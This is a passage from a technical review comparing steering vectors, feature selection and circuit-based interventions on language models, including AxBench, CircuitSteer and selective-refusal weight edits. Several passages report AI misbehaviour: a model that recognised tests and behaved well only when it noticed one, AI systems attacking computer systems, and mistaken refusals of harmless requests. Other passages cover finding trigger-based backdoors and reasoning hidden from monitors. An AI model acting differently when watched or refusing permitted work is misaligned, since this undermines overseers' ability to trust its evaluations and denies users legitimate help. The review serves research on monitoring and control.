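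Few studies test circuit interventions and steering vectors on the same task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), the best-known comparison of ways to control a model, covers learned features but not circuits. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on 500 concepts, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Google's Gemma 2.

The task was to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers used another 72 responses without it for comparison. They then steered the model at one of two layers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

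$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, but the overall score is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the bridge therefore gets 0, and so does gibberish about the bridge.

The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method gave a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The steering scores are averages over the two layers tested in each model.

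| Method | Steering, 2B model (0–2) | Steering, 9B model (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of internal vectors) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
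| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained by next-token prediction | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.912 |

Prompting did best overall, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Its score rose by half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while the score for a difference of means didn't change. This may not be a general trend, because only two model sizes were tested.

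A difference of means did better than an autoencoder feature in about 60% of comparisons, but both did badly in absolute terms. Increasing the strength doesn't solve this, because with every steering method the model followed its instructions less well as the strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept score also started to fall once the strength was too high.

A single direction can achieve much higher scores than these. In ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues trained a direction to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more likely at the same time. During training, the strength of the push depended on how strongly the direction detected the concept in the text. This direction scored more than twice as high as a difference of means, so much of the weakness comes from how researchers find the vector, not from using a single direction.

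However, training a vector doesn't guarantee that it will steer well. The vector trained only to predict the next token had the lowest score of all, but Hewitt cites later studies in which trained vectors steered better than differences of means and did less damage to the text. The training objective and the way of setting the vector's length probably matter a lot. Wu and colleagues gave their other learned directions a standard length, but the next-token vector was hard to use with one.

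### What AxBench can't settle

AxBench, whose scores are often used to judge autoencoder features, tests them only as steering vectors. Wu and colleagues added each feature's direction to the residual stream, but they did not suppress features that were already active or change several features in a circuit. The features' low scores therefore don't contradict the result of Marks and colleagues, who repaired a classifier by switching off gender features.

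AxBench's task also favours prompting. A prompt can easily make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but asking a model not to repeat itself won't stop every repetition loop. Ablation can't be expected to introduce a concept that the prompt doesn't call for, so a version of AxBench for circuit interventions would have to include tasks where the model already does something wrong.

Some of the autoencoders' poor results may come from their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic feature labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. For the 2B model, they also had to apply autoencoders trained on the base version to the chat version.

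In AxBench, each training example cost less than $0.00006 to write, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. Computing a difference-of-means steering vector from them takes only 144 forward passes. Choosing and testing the steering coefficient takes far more computation. AxBench tested 14 coefficients on 10 instructions, with answers of up to 128 tokens. That is up to 17,920 generated tokens per concept at each layer, and each token needs its own forward pass.

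Scoring the components of a circuit can also take little compute. With RelP, 300 pairs of prompts take about 600 forward passes and 300 backward passes, whatever the number of neurons. But testing one proposed edit on the Gemma 4 loops could take nearly 200,000 generated tokens. For both methods, then, testing an edit can take much more compute than finding it. The main difference is that circuits take more of the researcher's time, because they need prompts that isolate a behaviour and often a good deal of interpretation.

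### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues argued in a 2025 reply to AxBench that better feature selection closes much of the gap between autoencoder features and other methods. AxBench itself contains evidence that selection is a problem, because a feature can be active whenever a concept appears in the text and still do little to make the model write about it. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they detected the concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The probe directions show the problem even more clearly, with some of the best detection scores and some of the worst steering scores.

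A feature that appears to have no effect on one prompt may control the answer to another. The preliminary work from May 2026 at Anthropic that provided the earlier example of two "blue" features also examined two features that both seemed to be about green. Only one affected the answer when the researchers asked for the colour of grass. The other mattered when they asked for the hexadecimal code web designers use for green. Inhibiting it then changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

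The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked similar. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be the right one, and converted the rank of the right feature into a score:

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts on which the features were most active. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score only slightly, to 0.446. Adding the later features that each feature influences, instead of those tokens, improved it from 0.457 to 0.381. The model scored 0.355 when given all three kinds of information.

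Knowing what a feature connects to therefore helps predict whether it will steer the model, but the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking, and ten groups is a small sample. For now, the only reliable way to find out whether a feature will work on a given prompt is to try it.

### Neurons as steering vectors

Steering directions can also come from the output vectors of ordinary neurons. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons chosen without any training could steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods. That is better than AxBench's results would suggest for directions not trained for steering. But the two studies used different tests, so their results don't show that neurons are better than autoencoder features.

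Shone and Dunlap chose each neuron using the passages that activated it most, an automatic description, and a reading of the concepts its output promotes. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the final choice. The reading of the output matters because the other information can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automatic description of the Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" doesn't mention John.

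The sign of the activation also matters. That neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so a researcher who wanted to make "John" more likely would have to subtract the neuron's output vector. Adding the vector would presumably make "John" less likely.

When a neuron's output vector is used as a steering vector, it is added whether or not the neuron activates. So, as with any other steering vector, its strength is hard to set and it can affect unrelated text. But it can also introduce a concept where the neuron would not have activated.

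A neuron's output vector may also work at more than one layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning at most of them. This makes it more plausible to treat the vector as a direction with a stable effect, though the effect may be weaker at later layers because fewer components remain to respond to it.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who already has good examples of a behaviour may therefore gain little by looking for neurons.

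Neurons have a clearer advantage when the behaviour is unknown. Researchers need examples of a behaviour to compute a difference-of-means vector for it. Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They were looking for behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned model, such as backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without knowing in advance what to look for.

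### What laboratories now prioritise

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now chooses a practical problem first and tries the simplest methods on it, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. It turns to more complicated methods only if these fail.

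Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested how often it misbehaved, and the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need a complete circuit for recognising tests to learn that the original result was misleading.

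The 8% figure is harder to interpret. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model would behave outside a test, but steering can also cause bad behaviour. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which even random vectors weakened a model's refusals. The figure is therefore best compared with the results for other vectors of the same length, and with the model's behaviour in realistic situations that it doesn't recognise as tests.

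Nanda and colleagues also describe their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, but found it hard to say what an improvement on this measure was good for. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers based on a few features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but these classifiers generally didn't. Results on unlearning were similarly poor.

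They argue that the field's useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding, but they don't claim that complete explanations are impossible or that everyone should stop looking for them. A commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries, so choosing research by its expected uses might prevent such discoveries. This is a fair objection to choosing research that way, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that partial knowledge has already been enough to change what models do.

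Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus on breaking models down into components and describing how those components work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

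One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes monitoring internal activations more important. Another reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems, and investigators want to know why.

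These changes are only indirect evidence about whether control requires a full circuit. Both teams had other reasons to change course, especially the speed of AI progress, and much of Anthropic's new work concerns monitoring and investigation instead of control. To explain why a model attacked a computer system, an investigator needs some knowledge of the mechanisms involved, even if only for that incident, and finding a vector that stops the attack isn't enough.

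AxBench is more direct evidence on control, since prompting did best and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Together with the test on Sonnet 4.5, it suggests that people can often change a behaviour without knowing the full circuit. They are more likely to need that knowledge to predict which inputs an edit will miss or which other functions it will damage. In the toy example, only someone who knew about B could have predicted that ablating A would fail.

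Although some researchers have given up on detailed explanations, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire are still trying to describe individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. But there are many neurons to describe, and the number a model needs per token tends to rise with its size. inneratom-ai put the number at about 286,000 for the largest Gemma 3 model. The number rose much less in some other model families, by a factor of only 1.4 in IBM's Granite, so the difficulty may also depend on how developers design and train a model.

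## Using a circuit to choose where and what to steer

Researchers can combine the two methods by first finding a circuit, then using it to decide where to add a steering vector, which direction to add, or which inputs to steer. In the earlier toy example, a vector added only when component A was active would not have affected the prompts without a trigger.

A combined method can work well even if the circuit search contributed nothing, because a good vector may work almost anywhere. To find out whether the search mattered, researchers need to compare the results with those from steering at randomly chosen places or everywhere at once.

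### One vector per layer

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoder features to make a separate steering vector for each of several layers. The paper tests this mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with autoencoders at four layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders at five.

They start by running the model on examples of the behaviour, such as toxic text, and on contrasting examples. If a feature in one layer and a feature in the next layer with an autoencoder are both active on the same text, the pair is a candidate connection. The directions of the two features, $d_i$ and $d_j$, must also roughly agree:

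$$\frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert} > 0.1$$

This test is meant to stop vectors at successive layers from cancelling each other. A cosine similarity of 0.1 is low, but two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

The next step removes connections that appear in all kinds of text. Each connection gets the score

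$$S = P(\text{connection} \mid \text{target text}) - P(\text{connection} \mid \text{contrasting text})$$

A connection that appears in 40% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.3. The researchers keep the 30 connections with the highest scores, provided that they score above 0.05. If $F_\ell$ is the set of features at layer $\ell$ that belong to at least one of these connections, the vector for that layer is their average direction:

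$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|F_\ell|}\sum_{i \in F_\ell} d_i$$

They add these vectors at all the layers at once, multiplied by one shared coefficient.

This uses the word "circuit" loosely, because nobody changed one feature to see whether the other changed too. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria only approximate causal influence. Two autoencoders six layers apart can also find the same direction, because the residual stream carries it forward, so many connections may join two copies of one feature. A real step of computation, such as the one from "Texas" to "Austin", can join features with quite different directions, and the agreement test would discard it.

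### What CircuitSteer achieved

Saadatinia and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity on two datasets, anger in generated text, and agreement with the user's opinion on multiple-choice questions. They used a classifier to score toxicity and anger from 0 to 1, and scored agreement as the probability of the sycophantic answer. They called a setting usable if it lowered the average score by at least 0.02 and kept perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value.

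The table shows the largest usable reduction for CircuitSteer and for the best of eight other methods. (Inference-time intervention, or ITI, adds vectors to 20 attention heads that it selects with probes. SAE-SSV builds a vector from autoencoder features at one layer, and RepE adds a direction that it reads from the model's activations.)

| Model and behaviour | CircuitSteer | Best other method | Other methods with a usable setting |
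|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity (web text) | 0.113 | 0.119 (ITI) | 7 of 8 |
| Gemma, toxicity (comments) | 0.072 | 0.027 (ITI) | 1 of 8 |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 | 0.230 (ITI) | 6 of 8 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | – | 0 of 8 |
| Llama, toxicity (web text) | 0.128 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) | 4 of 8 |
| Llama, toxicity (comments) | 0.034 | 0.077 (ITI) | 7 of 8 |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 | 0.147 (RepE) | 4 of 8 |
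| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 (ITI) | 3 of 8 |

CircuitSteer was the only method with a usable setting in all eight conditions, but it had the largest reduction in only three. A plain instruction also beat it on Llama's sycophancy, with a reduction of 0.202. CircuitSteer's reduction in Llama's toxic comments was too small to distinguish from zero.

The definition of "usable" matters a lot here. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that a perplexity ratio near zero means repetitive text, yet they counted text as usable down to a ratio of 0.01. In a later test on Llama, CircuitSteer's ratio of 0.12 counted as usable, although text that is so much easier to predict may well be repetitive.

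The comparison with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard difference-of-means method, was also uneven, because CAA was applied in the last three layers of each model. A fairer test in Gemma applied CAA at the same four layers as CircuitSteer. CAA reduced toxicity by 0.232, twice as much as CircuitSteer, but only one of its six non-zero coefficients was usable, compared with all six for CircuitSteer. On sycophancy, CAA had no usable non-zero coefficient and CircuitSteer had three.

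Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that CircuitSteer's advantage comes from aligned directions rather than the number of layers. But the vectors they compared probably had very different lengths, because CircuitSteer averages many directions that partly cancel, while a CAA vector keeps the full size of the difference between activations. The same coefficient would then steer the model much more strongly with CAA, and smaller coefficients might have given CAA more usable settings.

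They also removed parts of the method one at a time, keeping the coefficient fixed for each model:

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No test of direction | Unusable | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only opposed directions | Unusable | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random projection instead of autoencoder | Unusable | 0.062 | Unusable | Unusable |
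| One layer only | Unusable | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

These results don't support the claim that every part is necessary. Steering one layer worked better than the full method on sycophancy in Llama and affected perplexity less (a ratio of 1.04 instead of 1.49). On toxicity in Gemma, dropping the direction test improved the result, and a random projection achieved most of the full method's effect. The strongest evidence for the full method is on sycophancy in Gemma, where every reduced version was unusable, but the full method lowered sycophancy by only about five percentage points.

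At a strong coefficient of −3, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 46% to 43% in Gemma and from 67.2% to 64.1% in Llama. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by about two points in each model. On harmless prompts, Gemma's median perplexity rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 or more for single-layer CAA. The method seems to do little damage to the models, but this may partly be because its vectors are short.

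### Choosing attention heads by their effect on long answers

Circuit searches usually score components by their effect on one token, but whether an answer is a poem depends on many tokens. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduced generative causal mediation, which scores attention heads by their effect on a whole answer.

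The researchers give the model two prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" ($p$) and "Talk in verse. What is time?" ($p'$), and save its answers, $r$ and $r'$. Then they return to the first prompt, replace one head's output with its value from the second, and calculate

$$\text{score}(n) = \log P(r' \mid p,\, n \leftarrow n(p')) - \log P(r \mid p,\, n \leftarrow n(p'))$$

The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a head can score highly by making many words slightly more verse-like. The researchers add steering vectors to the heads with the highest scores.

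The tests used three chat models with about 11 to 14 billion parameters. The aims were to make the model refuse harmless requests, criticise a user's work more, and write in verse. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

The experiments included both kinds of control. Across 120 combinations of coefficient and number of heads, the average success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for random heads. The gradient estimate, which needs less computation than patching, did equally well as patching. Heads chosen by zero ablation did no better than random ones, at 26%, which fits the earlier evidence that setting a head's output to zero is a poor way to measure its importance.

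But these averages include many unsuitable settings, and the gap can disappear at the best ones. In the Qwen model, steering every head with a coefficient of 1 succeeded on 94% of prompts for refusal, 100% for criticism and 94% for verse. Steering a random 10% of heads with a higher coefficient also reached 94% on refusal. Choosing the right heads therefore let fewer of them be steered, but it wasn't necessary for control. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that selection may matter more when steering several behaviours at once or concepts that a model represents weakly.

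Those figures come from the same 50 prompts that the researchers used to make the vectors. On other datasets, the success rate was 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse and only 10–30% for sycophancy. The sycophancy vectors came from prompts in which the user either loved or hated a piece of writing. A vector made this way may cause the model to respond as if the user hated the work, instead of ignoring the user's opinion.

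The type of component steered may matter more than exactly which components are chosen. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used vectors from probes to keep models from abandoning correct answers when challenged, and found that steering attention heads worked much better than steering MLPs.

### The same directions for finding heads and steering them

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, propose that one set of directions can both locate a circuit and steer the model. To study how a model names capitals, they run it on the single words "Paris" and "Rome" and subtract the final vectors to get a direction $\Delta r$. Then they run it on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and measure how far each component's output moves along that direction:

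$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\Delta o_n \cdot \Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta o_n$ is the difference in the component's contribution to the stream between the two prompts. This covers only direct contributions, so a further step passes credit back to earlier components. The method needs no gradients, and its circuits were nearly as good as those from EAP-IG. On the indirect object task, their distance from the full model (CMD) was 0.01 to 0.06 across four small models, compared with 0.00 to 0.03 for EAP-IG.

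For steering, the researchers used instructions such as "Answer with joy" to find directions for five emotions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They changed 25 attention heads, replacing the current emotion's direction with the target's. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of steered answers, compared with 53.1% when they simply prompted the model. The average hides large differences:

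| Emotion | Recognised after prompting | Recognised after steering | Factual accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Sadness | 53.1% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Surprise | 32.7% | 79.6% | 93% |
| Disgust | 75.5% | 67.3% | 78% |
| Anger | 55.1% | 24.5% | 96% |

Prompting was better for disgust and more than twice as good for anger. Average factual accuracy hardly changed, but steering towards negative emotions sometimes corrupted names, changing "Alexander Graham Bell" to "Alexander Bonniweeper" in one answer.

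Saurez and colleagues don't compare steering their 25 heads with steering 25 random heads or all the model's heads, so the experiment shows that the directions can steer, but not that the circuit search found the right heads to apply them to. They also chose the number of heads based on performance, which could make the steering results look better than they would on a new task.

### Features that a ranking by activation misses

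A common way to choose features is to rank them by how active they are on the concept. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for features that this ranking misses in FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt and random noise in four steps. They trained transcoders for its MLPs, picked one feature, and traced which earlier features raised or lowered its activation. The resulting graph of influences covers only part of the model, so they tested their conclusions by changing features and inspecting the finished images.

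One graph, which started from a feature for a baseball bat, included features that were active on the words "baseball" and "glove" but not on the name of the object. When the researchers inverted these context features, the model usually drew a plain wooden stick. When they inverted the features for the bat itself, it often drew another object, such as a ball. Annotators judged 48 images from each edit without knowing which edit had produced them. The object kept its shape but lost its identity in 87.5% of images after the context edit and in 27.1% after the bat edit.

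A graph can also reveal features that suppress a competing concept. In the graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that was active on the word "dog" and suppressed cat features. Ranking features by their activity on cats would not have found this suppressor. On prompts for a dog, inverting the suppressor alone produced no cats in 36 images. Inverting the dog features alone removed most of the dogs but produced only one cat. Inverting both the suppressor and the dog features, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 13 of 36 images. Because the strengths differed between the experiments, the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

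The best-controlled test concerned colours. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The researchers inverted a feature for red and three other features, varying only how they chose the other three. One annotator judged 240 images per row without knowing which method had produced them.

| How they chose the other three features | Right colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
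| No edit | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing what to steer by the graph worked better than choosing it by activity on the prompt. It also gave higher colour accuracy than choosing by co-activation, one of the criteria in CircuitSteer, though the difference was not statistically significant. It destroyed fewer objects than co-activation did, but it still destroyed the strawberry in all 30 attempts to turn it blue, presumably because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

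The test compared the graph with serious alternatives, changing the same number of features each time. This is arguably a harder test than a comparison with three random features, which it didn't include. In two other image models, where a vision-language model judged the results, the graph's lead over co-activation was larger. Each graph can take about 40 minutes to compute on one H100, a high-end AI processor, whereas CircuitSteer takes about 38 seconds to find its connections on an older processor.

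The graphs also helped show when to intervene. On average, the text prompt supplied 90% of the influence on the chosen image features at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72% of images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

### Deciding when to steer

Conditional steering adds a detector that decides when the vector applies. In logical implication steering, which Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, describes, someone writes a rule such as "if this is a maths problem, reason step by step". The method then changes the output of one attention block from $Wh$ to

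$$Wh + \alpha\, q\,\sigma(p^\top h - b)$$

Here $h$ contains the outputs of the block's heads, and $W$ is the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. The vector $p$ detects maths problems, and $q$ steers towards step-by-step reasoning. The function $\sigma$ is 1 if the detector's reading exceeds the threshold $b$ and 0 otherwise. Both $p$ and $q$ come from differences between average activations. In this case, the researcher adds a new "circuit" instead of using one the model already had.

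Kalajdzievski used 100 examples to add this rule to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared the rule with a steering vector that was always on. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Version | Relative accuracy on maths | Average tokens, maths | Average tokens, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 55.5% | 133 | 48 |
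| Vector always on | 72.2% | 255 | 100 |
| Vector with detector | 72.2% | 150 | 48 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 100% | 198 | 83 |

The detector is a good way to control when to steer, because it kept the whole improvement in accuracy and almost eliminated the extra text on other questions. But the method always steered at the middle layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether another layer would have worked better.

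The design also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the detector recognises 90% of maths problems and the vector works on 80% of those it recognises, the rule should succeed on about 72% of all maths problems. If the detection rate is low, the detector needs improving, and increasing the vector's coefficient wouldn't help.

Other conditional methods decide for every token. CAST switches its vector on when the residual stream is similar enough to a chosen direction, while DSAS uses a probe to adjust the vector's strength. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, go further and decide separately for each coordinate of the residual stream:

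$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h) \odot v\big)$$

The gate $g$ comes from CAST or DSAS. The fixed mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ keeps only coordinates whose values reliably differ between examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour. The mask $m^{\text{post}}$ changes with each token and keeps a coordinate only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. If a coordinate averages 4 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread, the method steers it when its value is 3 but not when it is 1.

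Without steering, 6.52% of continuations from Google's Gemma 3 4B were toxic. At settings that reduced capability by similar amounts, DSAS lowered this to 3.52%, and adding the two masks lowered it to 0.48%. Adding the masks to CAST lowered the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Fereidouni and colleagues compared their masks with another rule for choosing coordinates, but not with a random mask of the same size. A random mask would be a useful control because the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied still worked after many of their entries were removed at random.

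Steering can also combine detectors with a circuit search. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks attention heads with probes, then keeps only those whose removal reduces the bad behaviour. This excludes heads that carry information about the behaviour but don't cause it. The paper gives each remaining head its own vector and trains detectors for false claims and pressure from the user.

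### Restricting a weight edit to a circuit

Researchers can also use a circuit to choose which weights to edit. In *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) wanted models to refuse one category of request, such as help with crime, and still answer harmless questions. They used EAP-IG to score MLP units on pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and selected the highest-scoring share in each layer. The weights attached to these units usually made up less than 5% of the model.

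They then trained two copies of the model and allowed only those weights to change. One copy learned to refuse the harmful requests and the other learned to comply. The final edit adds the difference between them to the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

The edited model runs like any other, with no steering code. The table shows averages over the 30 combinations of six models and five categories of request.

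| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 23% | 1% |
| Steering vector, always on | 73% | 43% |
| Steering vector with CAST | 60% | 10% |
| Weight edit anywhere in the model | 64% | 14% |
| Weight edit restricted to the circuit | 62% | 4% |

The last two rows show that restricting the edit hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests, but cut mistaken refusals by more than two thirds. The researchers tuned the rival methods by hand and ran each experiment with one random seed, so a different strength might narrow the gap.

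The results for CAST show what happens when a detector fails. In one small Llama model, CAST's figures for crime were identical to those of the always-on vector, which suggests that the detector turned steering on for every request. In another, CAST refused only 9.8% of sexual requests while the always-on vector refused 59%, so the detector probably left steering off too often.

As a control, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the units with the *lowest* scores. In Gemma 3 4B, this made the model refuse more harmful requests than editing the circuit did in four of the five categories. But in four categories it made the model refuse 13% to 38% of harmless requests, compared with 1% to 5% for the circuit. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the low-scoring units did worse in every category except crime. Training can therefore create refusals in parts of the model that the search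 scored as unimportant, much as earlier work found that a fact can be changed by editing somewhere other than where it seems to be stored. Using the circuit mainly helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Randomly chosen units would have been a better control, since the lowest-scoring ones may be unusual in other ways.

The edits lowered Gemma's MMLU score by less than one percentage point, but the crime edit lowered the Llama model's score by six. The edits were also less specific than intended. On a separate benchmark, the crime edit raised Gemma's refusals of requests for legal advice from 20% to 80%. Kasliwal and colleagues describe this as beneficial transfer, but it would be an off-target effect for someone who wanted to change only the response to crime.
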